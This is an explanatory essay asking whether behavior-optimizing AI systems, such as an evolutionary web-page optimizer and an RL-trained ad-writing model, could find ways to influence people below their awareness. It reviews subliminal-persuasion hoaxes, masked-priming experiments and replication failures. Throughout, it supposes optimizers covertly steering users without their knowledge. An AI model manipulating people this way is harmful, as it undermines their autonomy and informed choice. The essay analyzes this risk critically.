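# Can AI systems that optimize on human behavior find ways to influence people below their awareness?

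## What it means to influence someone below awareness

A person is influenced below awareness when something changes what they do, choose or believe and they cannot report the cause. Psychologists have studied such influence since the 1880s, mostly with faint or very brief stimuli, and advertisers have claimed to practice it since the 1950s. Websites, advertising systems and chatbots now record what people click, buy, choose or rate, and their operators use those records to adjust the software to do more of whatever scores well. In principle, this process could find a way to influence people that neither the users nor the operators would recognize.

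Ascend, a commercial program, is an example of a system that optimizes on human behavior. Sentient Technologies sold it to websites that wanted more visitors to buy or sign up. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes a run on a site that connects people with online education programs. The site's designers picked nine elements of a page, such as the banner and the shape of the button's corners, and gave each between two and nine options, for a total of 381,024 possible pages. Ascend started by showing live visitors 37 of these, each one change away from the existing page. It dropped the pages that did badly, recombined the elements of those that did well, added an occasional random change, and showed the resulting pages to new visitors. After 60 days it had tried 111 pages in 599,008 interactions. A separate test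 then confirmed that the best page got 43.5% more visitors to take the desired step than the human-designed page.

The developers later explained the page's success by saying that a bright background drew the eye to the search box and that a white button with black text stood out against it. That may well be right, but the program did not use this explanation, and would have kept the same page even if no designer could have named the reason. Nothing on the page was hidden. Visitors saw the colors, but they presumably did not know that other colors would have made them less likely to click.

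### Searching without a theory

Ascend is an optimizer, meaning a procedure that tries variants, measures a result and keeps what scores best. The simplest optimizer is an A/B test, in which a live service randomly gives users different versions and compares what they do. Training an AI model can also work this way. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a language model to rewrite advertisements so that more people would click on them. They took past ads that differed only in their text and marked the wording with more clicks per view as better. They used these pairs to build a reward model, a second model that scores any ad text. They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The language model wrote ads, the reward model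 scored them, and each round made high-scoring text more likely. In a ten-week A/B test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those given the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained only to imitate good examples.

Behavioral feedback means the measured responses used to score an optimizer's results, such as clicks, purchases, ratings and time spent. Jiang and colleagues treat every click, or failure to click, as a small human judgment, so thousands of people "rate" each ad without meaning to. Their procedure and Ascend's need only a score and enough variants, not a theory of persuasion or an intention to manipulate anyone.

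Optimizing for the score can also produce results the makers did not want. The Meta team had to add a length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. Clicks were also only a stand-in for purchases. Advertisers mostly want purchases, but these are so rare that they make a much noisier signal.

### Four claims in one

The idea that an optimizer could steer people below their awareness contains four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

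1. A channel exists. Some feature of what people see or hear changes their behavior in a repeatable direction.
2. A search can find that channel, using the noisy feedback and the number of people that a real service has.
3. The effect is large enough to matter.
4. The people affected cannot detect or report it.

Ascend's results support the first three claims for something as ordinary as page design, but they are no evidence either way on the fourth, because nobody asked the visitors what they had noticed. Laboratory experiments often have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, a critique of research methods in this field, discusses an experiment by Wildegger and colleagues in which a briefly flashed line changed how fast people reported the tilt of a second line. The experimenters were careful about what their participants could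 see, but the effect was only 6 milliseconds, and they chose the stimulus themselves rather than finding it through a search.

A case would be worrying only if all four claims held for the same channel. An argument can easily seem alarming if it combines the effect size of a visible advertisement with the invisibility of a flashed word, even though these are different channels.

### Unseen and unrecognized

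"Below awareness" is itself ambiguous. Richard Gafford, in *The Operational Potential of Subliminal Perception*, a secret CIA paper of 1958 that the agency cleared for release in 1994, distinguished four things of which a person may be unaware:

- The behavior itself. Someone may whisper without realizing it, or walk toward a trap without knowing that the trap is there.
- The link between the behavior and a stimulus. An interrogator says "Right" after some statements and stays noncommittal after others, and the person answering does not realize that this is shaping the answers.
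- The stimulus, because it is too slight. Gafford's examples are a very faint sound and a quick flash of light.
- The nature of the stimulus and its link to the behavior, because of inattention. The person has vague sensations but does not register their source or their meaning. Gafford thought a great deal of ordinary social behavior worked this way, since keeping track of every cue all the time would be too much of a strain.

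Gafford doubted that subliminal messages would be of much practical use to intelligence officers, but the division holds up well either way. For judging an optimizer, it reduces to the distinction between unseen stimuli and unrecognized influences. An unseen stimulus is something the person does not consciously perceive, like the faint sound. An unrecognized influence comes from something the person did perceive but does not know had any effect, like the interrogator's "Right". Inattention mostly belongs with unrecognized influence, because the person could have noticed the cue, though a cue that someone entirely failed to take in is close to unseen. Unawareness of one's own behavior matters less here, because people who click or buy generally know that they did, even if they lose count of the minutes they spent scrolling.

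Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish subliminal stimuli, which people can't consciously perceive, from visible stimuli that influence people without their noticing. Pratte and Rouder (2009) objected to this in the case of a famous and since disputed experiment, which reported that people walked out of the laboratory more slowly after reading words related to old age. The words were in plain view, and participants could have kept them in mind and adjusted their walking if they had wished, so any effect was not subliminal.

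The same confusion appears in the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives two readings of the phrase. The narrow reading covers only stimuli too weak for conscious perception. The broad reading covers any technique whose target is likely to remain unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effect on their decisions and beliefs. Almost nothing on a normal web page would count under the narrow reading. Ascend's background colors might count under the broad one, although the ban also depends on significant harm. The word "subliminal" is clearest when it refers only to unseen stimuli.

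Systems that optimize on human behavior already vary wording, color, order and timing, all of which are visible. To exploit a stimulus that people don't consciously perceive, a system would need control over something like single video frames or sounds at the edge of hearing. It would also have to keep the stimulus in the narrow range where it is too weak to notice but strong enough to register. Gafford pointed out that this range differs greatly between people, and within the same person over time.

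### Why "I saw nothing" is weak proof

Psychologists use two thresholds to decide whether someone was aware of a stimulus. Vokey's textbook chapter *Subliminal Messages* defines the subjective threshold as the level at which people say they are just guessing. The objective threshold is the lower level at which they do no better than chance, even when they must pick an answer.

People can identify words much more accurately than they think they can. Dienes (2004), in *Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States*, describes an experiment by Cheesman and Merikle in which people saw one of four color words, followed by a mask, a pattern that interrupts the processing of the word. The experimenters shortened the interval between word and mask until participants said they were performing at chance, which was 25%. At that interval, participants still named the right word 66%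 of the time.

When people score above chance on trials they call guesses, the cause could be unconscious perception or caution about saying they saw something. Vokey treats awareness as a continuum, where how much evidence people want before they say "I saw it" depends on the task and the consequences of a mistake. Someone with a faint impression may call it a guess unless they are completely sure, and a few such trials are enough to raise the score above chance.

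Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, designed a test that does not depend on where people draw that line. Nine observers judged the tilt of a faint striped patch in each of two displays, one of which contained no patch, and bet on the judgment they trusted more. If people could perceive the tilt without awareness, they would judge it correctly more than half the time but still bet at random between the patch and the blank. Peters and Lau found no sign of this, and the bets beat chance as soon as the judgments did. In their informal survey of the field, 94% of respondents believed in subliminal processing, but 64% did not think the literature had convincingly demonstrated it.

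The objective threshold is stricter, but researchers still disagree about what a correct guess shows, according to the review *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). If unconscious processing can help people guess correctly, a test that counts every above-chance score as awareness will mistake some unconscious processing for awareness. It is also hard to establish that people are scoring at chance. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* points out that short awareness tests on small groups miss weak awareness, which often shows up when researchers pool data from many experiments.

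Excluding the participants who saw something does not solve this. Wildegger and colleagues excluded 5 of their 20 participants for scoring above chance on the awareness test and analyzed the rest. But scores on such a test depend on both ability and luck. Some of the people who score at chance could see the stimulus a little but were unlucky, so the remaining group is more aware than its scores suggest.

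Much the same is true of unrecognized influence. A user's statement that the colors of a page made no difference is only a self-report. A stricter test would ask users to guess which way the page was pushing them and check whether they guessed better than chance.

### How large an effect is

Researchers compare effects across experiments using the effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individuals within the groups.

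Suppose a site measures how long people stay. Visitors to the old version average 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds stay between 20 and 40 minutes. If visitors to a new version average 34 minutes with the same spread, d is the 4-minute difference divided by 10, or 0.4. If d were 0.02, they would average 30.2 minutes, twelve seconds more than with the old version.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a more intuitive way to express an effect size (d), as the chance that a random person from the new group has a higher value than a random person from the other group. That chance is 61% for d = 0.4 and 50.6% for d = 0.02, which is close to a coin toss. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, but Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention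 that reliably lowered suicide rates would be well worth having at d = 0.1.

Scale matters in commerce as well. Suppose that visitors to a site buy something when their inclination to buy passes some cutoff, that inclinations follow a bell curve, and that 5% of visitors buy. A shift of d = 0.4 in everyone's inclination would raise the share of buyers to almost 11%, and a shift of d = 0.02 would raise it to 5.2%. No visitor could plausibly feel the smaller shift, but it would add about 2,100 buyers per million visitors. On the same assumptions, Ascend's 43.5% improvement, from a starting rate of 5.61%, corresponds to a d of only about 0.2. A change that is very valuable to a business can therefore be a small effect by psychologists' standards, although smaller effects take more people to detect.

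Effect sizes in published research should be adjusted downward, because publication bias inflates them on average. Journals have long preferred positive results, and null results tend to stay unpublished. With 20 people in each group, for example, a difference has to reach roughly d = 0.64 to be statistically significant by the usual test. A study of that size on a tiny effect will either find nothing significant, and probably go unpublished, or report a large effect by luck.

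The best check is a preregistered replication, in which researchers repeat an earlier study after publicly committing to their methods and analysis before collecting data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, after reviewers had checked each plan. They found that 55.1% of the claims replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, roughly equivalent to a fall from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2 for two groups of equal size. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* cites a steeper drop in a project on 28 psychological effects, where the median fell from d = 0.60 to d = 0.15.

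A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many published studies, does not remove the bias because it still leaves out the missing studies. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) discusses a comparison of 15 psychological phenomena in which meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large as those from replications run across many laboratories.

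Optimizers have a version of the same problem. The highest-scoring of 111 web pages wins partly on quality and partly by luck, so its score during the search tends to be too high. Ascend's winner scored 46.6% better than the original page during the search and 43.5% better in a separate test afterwards on new visitors. The developers found this modest drop only because they ran the second test.

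## Hoaxes and commercial claims about subliminal persuasion

Nobody ever published the experiment behind the most famous result on subliminal persuasion, and it may not have happened. This is a more basic problem than publication bias, which distorts the record of real experiments.

### Vicary's popcorn experiment

At a press conference on September 12, 1957, market researcher James Vicary said he had installed a tachistoscope, a device that projects images very briefly, in a movie theater in Fort Lee, New Jersey. For six weeks, he said, it had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" over the film every five seconds, for 1/3,000 of a second each time. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%, and he put the audience at 45,699 people. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) takes these details from a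 history by Charles Acland, who suspects the audience figure was a wild estimate.

The news caused an outcry, and Britain, Australia and the main association of American broadcasters soon banned the technique. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, cites polls showing that 41% of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising within nine months. By the early 1980s the figure was 81%, and more than two thirds of those people believed it sold products.

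Specialists doubted the experiment from the start. The Advertising Research Foundation pressed Vicary in 1958 for his data and a description of his procedures, but he never published either. One of the most detailed accounts of the experiment appeared in *Senior Scholastic*, a magazine for junior-high students. *Scientific American* reported in August 1958 that three psychologists at the University of Michigan had dismissed the theater test as vague and uncontrolled. Without a comparison, hot weather or a hungrier crowd could explain a rise in sales. The flashes were also implausibly short, at 1/3,000 of a second. Vokey puts that well below the objective threshold, under which people cannot even guess what they were shown, and says there is no compelling evidence that such stimuli affect anyone.

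Vicary tried to answer his critics with demonstrations. According to Pratkanis, the machine sometimes failed, and when it worked the audience felt little urge to obey its messages. Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, then challenged Vicary to a controlled test supervised by an independent research firm. Sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not change. According to B&T, an Australian advertising magazine, the manager of the original theater also told a trade paper that the experiment had made no difference there.

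In 1962 Vicary gave an interview to *Advertising Age*, and writers disagree about what he admitted. Pratkanis says Vicary confessed to fabricating the study to attract customers to a failing business, and Vokey says he admitted making the whole thing up. But the words Pratkanis quotes are milder. In them, Vicary said that his company had done only the research it needed to file for a patent, that its data were "too small to be meaningful", and that it should not have used them for promotion. Ornes (2008), in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, mentions only the shortage of data. Sources also disagree about the word "gimmick". Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* applies it to the experiment, while The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* says Vicary was talking about the invention.

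Vicary may have inflated a small test or invented the whole thing. The sales figures are worthless either way, because a six-week test on 45,699 people would have produced more than a small amount of data. The patent would have done little to support his claims. Vokey notes that a rival company, Precon, received a patent in 1962 for a way of inserting subliminal messages because its device could insert them. Precon did not have to show that the messages worked.

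### The Canadian broadcast

The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran a more informative test in 1958 on *Close-Up*, a popular Sunday-night program. It told viewers about Vicary's study and said it would try the technique on them, without revealing the message. It then flashed "Phone Now" 352 times. The National Academies' *Subliminal Self-Help*, a review of the evidence on self-help products, reports that telephone company records showed no increase in use and that local stations reported no extra calls.

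Nearly 500 viewers sent letters, and none guessed the message. Pratkanis says almost half reported being hungry or thirsty during the show. But according to the National Academies, almost half felt compelled to "do something", and many felt an urge to eat or drink.

Viewers had just heard a story about popcorn and Coca-Cola, which might have made them hungry in a way that a message about telephoning would not. Most likely, they guessed what the message was meant to do and then noticed, or produced, the matching feeling. The letters are weak evidence of how common this was, since people with something to report were more likely to write and some viewers would have been hungry on any Sunday evening. The telephone records are better evidence because they do not depend on what anyone felt or remembered. They count against a large effect, although normal variation in calls could have hidden a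 very small one.

### Gafford's doubts about practical use

Vicary's story reached the CIA as well. Gafford thought that the advertisers' argument contained "several mighty leaps in logic", because it combined effects that laboratories had demonstrated only to a limited degree. He still worked out what an intelligence officer would need to use the technique, and concluded that its feasibility was "exceedingly limited".

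Part of the trouble was that people's thresholds vary. In most of the laboratory studies, researchers had first spent a long time adjusting the stimulus to each participant, who cooperated fully. An officer could not do this with a target and would have to present the message over a wider range of intensities. It would often fail to register, and at other times the target would see it and become suspicious.

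A message that did register might still have the wrong effect. It was supposed to trigger a motive the person already had, but an officer could rarely know which motives were active at that moment. Gafford expected some people to do nothing, some to do something irrelevant, and some to do the exact opposite of what the officer wanted. He had seen the same danger in earlier research on hypnosis and conditioning, which occasionally produced dramatic results but did not do so reliably.

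His last objection was that if a hidden message pushed someone toward doing something abnormal, they would still notice what they were doing and would then have all the usual reasons to stop.

In 1978, police in Wichita, Kansas, tried something close to what Gafford had considered. They let a television station flash "Now call the chief" during a report on the serial killer known as BTK, hoping he would turn himself in. Scientific American notes that he remained free until 2005. This single attempt is weak evidence about whether subliminal messages work, particularly because nobody knows whether he was watching.

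Gafford's objections are strongest when someone needs a particular person to do a particular thing that the person would normally resist, and weaker for commerce. A theater only needs the extra buyers to outnumber the customers the message puts off, and customers who notice themselves buying popcorn have no reason to stop. Variable thresholds are still a problem for a theater because it shows everyone the same flash. Software on a phone could adjust the stimulus for each user, but only if it could tell what that user had perceived.

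### Hidden words in advertisements

After Vicary, sellers of subliminal advertising also faced a technical limit. A single frame lasts 1/24 of a second in an ordinary film and 1/30 of a second on American television, at least a hundred times longer than Vicary's flashes. Messaris inserted the two slogans, one television frame at a time, into a clip from *Picnic*, the film that was supposedly showing in Fort Lee. He reports that viewers can't always read them but can tell something is there.

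In the 1970s, Wilson Bryan Key, a former professor at the University of Western Ontario, wrote popular books arguing that advertisers hid sexual words and images in still pictures. His best-known example was an advertisement for Gilbey's gin, where the reflections in three ice cubes could be read as the letters S, E and X. Key showed it to more than a thousand people, and 62% reported feeling "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". Pratkanis points out that Key did not show anyone the same picture without the letters, so the letters could have raised that percentage, lowered it or had no effect.

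Key's other studies had the same gap. Vokey describes one in which 80% of students preferred one of four rums in an advertisement. Key attributed the preference to the words "u buy", which he saw printed backward in the picture. But the preferred rum also had a larger bottle, a darker color, a fancier glass and the words "extra special" on its label.

Vokey and Don Read ran the missing comparison. They embedded the word "sex" in some copies of photographs and three-letter nonsense strings in others, and left the rest unaltered. Participants saw the embedded words only after the researchers pointed them out. The hidden "sex" had no effect on how well people remembered the photographs, which counts against Key's claim that such words make an advertisement more memorable. The experiment did not test arousal or buying.

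According to Messaris, Acland found a few academic studies that gave weak evidence that flashed or camouflaged messages work. Those studies compared a hidden message with no message. An advertiser would also want to know whether hiding a message works better than showing it, and Messaris found no research on subliminal advertising that had tested this. The nearest evidence he cites is an experiment with a specially designed video game, in which obvious product placement made a product easier to remember without making it less appealing.

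### Self-help tapes with the wrong labels

By the late 1980s the main subliminal product was the self-help cassette. Listeners heard music or ocean waves, and manufacturers promised that inaudible sentences underneath would build confidence, improve memory or help with weight loss. By one estimate, Americans spent $50 million on such tapes in 1987.

Pratkanis, Jay Eskenazi and Anthony Greenwald tested subliminal self-help tapes on volunteers who were interested in them. They measured the volunteers' memory and self-esteem, then gave each one a commercial tape of classical music to take home, with hidden messages meant to improve one or the other. To separate what was on a tape from what the listener believed was on it, they put the wrong label on half of the tapes, so some people who thought they were working on their self-esteem were playing a memory tape, and vice versa. The volunteers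 listened every day for five weeks and then took the tests again.

The tapes had no appreciable effect on memory or self-esteem, but about half of the volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised, whether or not the label was correct. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says* reports that people given "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as people given "memory" tapes to say their self-esteem had improved.

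Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues published the larger study, *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, in 1991. In three runs with 237 people in total, neither the memory tapes nor the self-esteem tapes did what their manufacturers claimed. Scores for both memory and self-esteem rose somewhat in all groups, which the researchers called a placebo effect, although practice at the tests might explain some of the rise. More than a third of the participants had the illusion of improving in the specific area named on their tape's label.

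Pratkanis says the combined data could reveal quite small effects. A simple comparison between two halves of a group of 237 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.37. Testing people before and after makes smaller effects detectable, but an effect of d = 0.02 would still almost certainly have been missed, though one that small hardly matters to someone deciding whether to buy a tape.

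The tapes may also have contained no hidden speech. The National Academies describe work by the psychologist Philip Merikle, who made about 40 voice prints from four companies' cassettes and found no sign of speech. Because very weak speech might not show up in a voice print, he also asked people to tell apart two cassettes that were identical except that one supposedly contained messages, and they could not do so reliably. If the tapes in the 1991 study were similar, that study showed that the products were useless but did not test whether faint speech can influence anyone.

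The experiment shows that people can sincerely report an influence that never occurred. Users surveyed about whether software had changed them could make the same mistake.

### Cambridge Analytica

A more recent case of oversold influence is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's campaign in 2016. It claimed that it could predict people's personalities from their data and tailor political messages to fit. The advertisements were in plain view, so any hidden effect would have depended on voters not recognizing that someone had matched the messages to their fears or habits. Some of the data came from a Facebook personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate.

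In October 2020, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament on her office's investigation of Cambridge Analytica and its parent company, SCL. It found that they had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. SCL had claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which appeared to be an exaggeration. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some staff doubted the predictions and worried that the company's publicity did not match its work.

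The data was misused, and Denham's office had fined Facebook £500,000 over it in 2018. Her investigation undermines Cambridge Analytica's claims about its powers, but it did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, and it leaves open how much personality targeting can do if done more competently.

### What a hoax can show

People who believed in subliminal persuasion because of Vicary's experiment should believe in it less now that the experiment has been exposed as a hoax. This does not prove that the effect is impossible, because a fabricated experiment provides no evidence either way. The failed tests are more informative, but each covers only a particular stimulus and effects above a certain size.

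Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) responded to Pratkanis in *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*. They accepted what he said about Vicary and the tapes, but thought that such articles gave readers an incomplete picture. Researchers had reported laboratory experiments in which briefly flashed stimuli could affect people's judgments and, in a handful of cases, their behavior. Researchers later reported that a flashed brand name could sway the choices of thirsty people.

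Such results can support the existence of subliminal influence and still count against Vicary's claim. In a 1996 press release, *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior*, the University of Washington said that the influence of a single subliminal word was gone in about a tenth of a second. The effect Vicary claimed would have had to last until moviegoers reached the lobby.

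## Experiments with words and images people cannot consciously see

Most laboratory evidence for subliminal influence comes from masked priming. Priming means exposing someone to a word, image or idea to see whether it changes a later response. In masked priming, a mask makes the prime hard to see. These experiments are much better controlled than anything Vicary described, but most measure how fast people press a key, which is very different from measuring what they buy or believe.

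### One masked-priming trial

In an influential experiment from 1998, Dehaene and colleagues asked people to say whether a number was smaller or larger than 5. With the typical timings that Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet (2009), in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, found for tasks of this kind, one trial goes like this:

1. A row of meaningless symbols appears.
2. The prime, such as the number 1, replaces it for about 40 milliseconds.
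3. A second mask covers the prime.
4. About a tenth of a second after the prime first appeared, a clearly visible target appears, such as the number 3.
5. The participant presses one key for "smaller" or another for "larger", as fast as possible.

Here the correct key is the same for the prime and the target. If the prime had been 8, the correct keys would have differed, and people would have answered slightly more slowly on average. The priming effect is the average response time on mismatched trials minus the average on matched ones. Experimenters need hundreds of trials per person because response times vary between trials by much more than the priming effect. Many also give an awareness test at the end, showing the same sequences but asking people to identify the prime.

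Van den Bussche and colleagues combined 54 studies, eight of them unpublished. The average effect was 0.80 for tasks like the one above, and 0.47 when people read words aloud or judged whether a string of letters was a word. To get these numbers, they divided the priming effect by how much it differs between individuals. The effect size d used so far divides by how much individuals differ from each other, which is usually a much larger number, so the same priming effect would usually give a much smaller d. If priming effects follow a bell curve, 0.80 means that about 79% of people were faster on matched trials, even if only slightly.

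If the gain averages 10 milliseconds and has a standard deviation of 12.5 milliseconds across people, the effect size based on that deviation is 10/12.5, or 0.80. If the same people's overall response times have a standard deviation of 80 milliseconds, the ordinary d is 10/80, or about 0.13.

*The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed five experiments by Berkovitch and Dehaene in which a hidden word shared a grammatical property with the target word, such as being a noun. This match sped up responses by only 3 to 16 milliseconds.

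Part of the effect may come from practice rather than from understanding the prime. In the number task, priming was almost twice as strong when the primes had also served as targets. Someone who has pressed "smaller" for a visible 1 dozens of times may link the shape directly to the key. But Van den Bussche and colleagues still found priming with new primes, and with categories as large as animals, where people could hardly have prepared a response to every member. So people probably do process some of a hidden word's meaning.

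### How hidden the primes are

Van den Bussche and colleagues also estimated how much priming would remain if people scored exactly at chance on the awareness test. For the categorizing tasks, the estimate was 0.44, about half the average effect. Its accuracy depends on how well the awareness tests work, and Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found serious problems with such tests in research on grammar.

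A pooled analysis of awareness tests from 16 experiments, with 328 participants in total, showed that people could identify the primes slightly better than chance. Nine of the 16 experiments had found no statistically significant sign of this on their own. The average sensitivity (d′, a measure of how well people tell stimuli apart, where zero is pure guessing) was 0.11, which means being right about 52% of the time when choosing between two equally likely answers. An experiment would have needed 49 people to detect this with 80% probability, and the largest had 39.

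The tests were also unreliable, meaning a person's score on half of the trials poorly predicted their score on the other half. In Berkovitch and Dehaene's five experiments, the best awareness test had a reliability of 0.49, where 1 is perfect consistency. This weakens a common argument for unconscious processing, that people who saw more of the primes showed no more priming. With measurements this noisy, awareness and priming scores could look unrelated even if awareness caused all of the priming. When Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues corrected for the noise, the data were compatible with any correlation from −1 to 1.

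They then tested whether people's reaction speeds carried more information about the primes than their guesses did, as one would expect if much of the processing were unconscious. Speeds carried slightly more on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Meyen and colleagues reassessed 15 classic masked-priming studies and got a similar result.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to prove that the mind can process grammar without any awareness, but it matters less for covert influence. A phone user who could identify a hidden word 52% of the time would have almost no chance of describing it or complaining about it. The pooled experiments also came from only four studies, all on grammar, so other kinds of prime may be easier or harder to notice.

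### Why excluding people who saw the prime can fail

As in Wildegger's experiment, dropping the people who score above chance does not solve the problem. If 100 people can each identify the prime 60% of the time, and each takes a test with 20 two-choice questions, they will get 12 right on average, but about 24 of them will get 10 or fewer by bad luck. A researcher who drops everyone above chance, which is 10 right, keeps those 24 as the "unaware" group, although they saw the primes just as well as the 76 who were dropped. On a second test, the 24 would average 12 right, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

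People differ in what they can see, so a low score is some evidence of low awareness, but it may not be enough. Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, simulated 50 people whose true accuracy at seeing the primes varied around 60%. On a deliberately noisy test, 18 of them scored below chance, even though the true accuracy of 14 of those 18 was above chance.

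Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, showed how this can make an unconscious effect appear where there is none. In one simulation of 200 people, a single underlying quantity drove both awareness and priming, so there was no unconscious process. The priming score averaged 101 overall and 64 among people whose measured awareness was zero or below. A researcher using the usual method would have reported that 64 as strong unconscious priming.

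Some researchers who study unconscious processing have accepted this criticism. In *Progressing, not regressing* (2023), Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues propose a statistical test that estimates how large an effect the misclassified people could produce alone, then checks whether the observed effect is larger. They also found that only 4 of the 18 experiments they could analyze had an awareness test with acceptable reliability.

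But they point out that even a good test would look unreliable if nobody could see the prime. People's scores would then differ only by chance, so their scores on one half of the test would not predict their scores on the other.

### Unconscious arithmetic

Exclusions were central to a dispute over one of the boldest claims in the field. *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (Sklar, Levy and colleagues, 2012) reported that people could solve problems such as 9 − 3 − 4 without being aware of them. The experimenters showed each problem to one eye for up to two seconds, hid it by showing a rapidly changing pattern to the other eye, and then timed how fast people named a visible number. People named the number faster when it was the correct answer, but this held only for subtraction, not for addition, which is normally easier.

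Sklar and colleagues excluded more than half of the participants because they had noticed the hidden problems. According to Rothkirch and colleagues, the remaining participants in one of the two arithmetic experiments still scored 52% on the awareness test, reliably above chance. Sklar and colleagues replied that their awareness tests were unusually reliable, which should limit regression to the mean. But Shanks had already reproduced their pattern in a simulation with a fairly reliable test and no unconscious arithmetic.

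Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. The first, by Karpinski and colleagues in 2016, found an effect for addition but not for subtraction, the reverse of the original, as Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reported. Two critics, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann, then found a coding error in the study. According to Snopes (2017), the effect disappeared once the error was fixed, and the researchers retracted their paper. FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2018 study by Karpinski and colleagues that found only a weak effect for unconscious subtraction.

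In *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, Tal and Mudrik (2024) tested a related claim by Ric and Muller, that people can follow a hidden instruction. Participants were shown the word "add" or "feel" for 30 milliseconds, then two digits for 20 milliseconds, then a mask for 1.2 seconds. A visible character then appeared, and they had to say whether it was a number. Anyone who had obeyed a hidden "add" with the digits 2 and 3 should have responded faster to a 5. Tal and Mudrik ran two preregistered experiments with 126 people each and found no such effect in either. In the first, they adjusted the contrast for each participant to make the hidden text as strong as possible while keeping it invisible.

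A hidden message like "eat popcorn" would also have to get people to follow an instruction, which is harder than using a hidden digit 1 to speed up a key press they have already practiced. The evidence that masked priming works is much stronger for the practiced key press.

### Brands, prices and likings

A few experiments have tested choices closer to those a company would care about. *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) used the name of a drink, Lipton Ice, as a hidden prime. According to Mind Power News' *Subliminal Advertising May Work After All* (2009), 61 volunteers in one experiment watched strings of capital Bs and counted how often a lower-case b appeared, which kept their eyes on the screen. The comparison drink was Spa Rood, a mineral water that the researchers considered equally well known and thirst-quenching.

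In both experiments by Karremans and colleagues, people exposed to the hidden name were more likely to choose Lipton Ice and to say they intended to drink it, but only if they were thirsty.

Huestegge's conference abstract *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* reports that a team at the University of Würzburg tried to repeat this with larger groups. In the first experiment, the team made some of the 230 participants thirsty and flashed either a beverage brand or a similar nonsense word. Some of the results hinted at an effect. In the second experiment, the team made all 146 participants as thirsty as it could and found no effect on their choices.

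The second experiment is the better test because the team knew beforehand what it was looking for. If half of the 146 people were shown the brand name, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 72% in the share choosing the drink. But it would often have missed smaller rises, including a rise of five points, which would still be valuable to a company.

Researchers have tested numbers as well as names. People who consider an arbitrary number before making an estimate tend to give an answer closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler and Englich reported in 2005 that when people took their time answering, numbers they could not consciously see also had this effect. A year later, another group found the effect only when people had to answer quickly.

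Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, ran preregistered replications of both studies. For the first, they showed 165 people either 10,000 or 40,000, flashed ten times for 33 milliseconds each, before asking them to estimate the price of a mid-range car in euros. People shown the higher number gave an average estimate of about 19,400 euros, compared with 24,400 for those shown the lower one. This is the opposite of anchoring, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. There was no anchoring even though some participants could partly make out the numbers.

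In the second replication, 170 participants were shown 17-millisecond flashes of the number 10 or 90, then estimated the probability that a lung disease would return to India within a year. Röseler and colleagues found no reliable effect, with or without time pressure. They had to change one exclusion rule and move part of the second study online during the pandemic, but neither change seems to have affected the results.

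Together, the two replications make an effect larger than about d = 0.22 unlikely. The two experiments by Mussweiler and Englich had averaged 0.69. This is strong evidence against subliminal anchoring as psychologists had described it, but an optimizer could benefit from a much smaller effect. The replications do not rule out an effect as large as that of Ascend's winning web page, which was only about 0.2.

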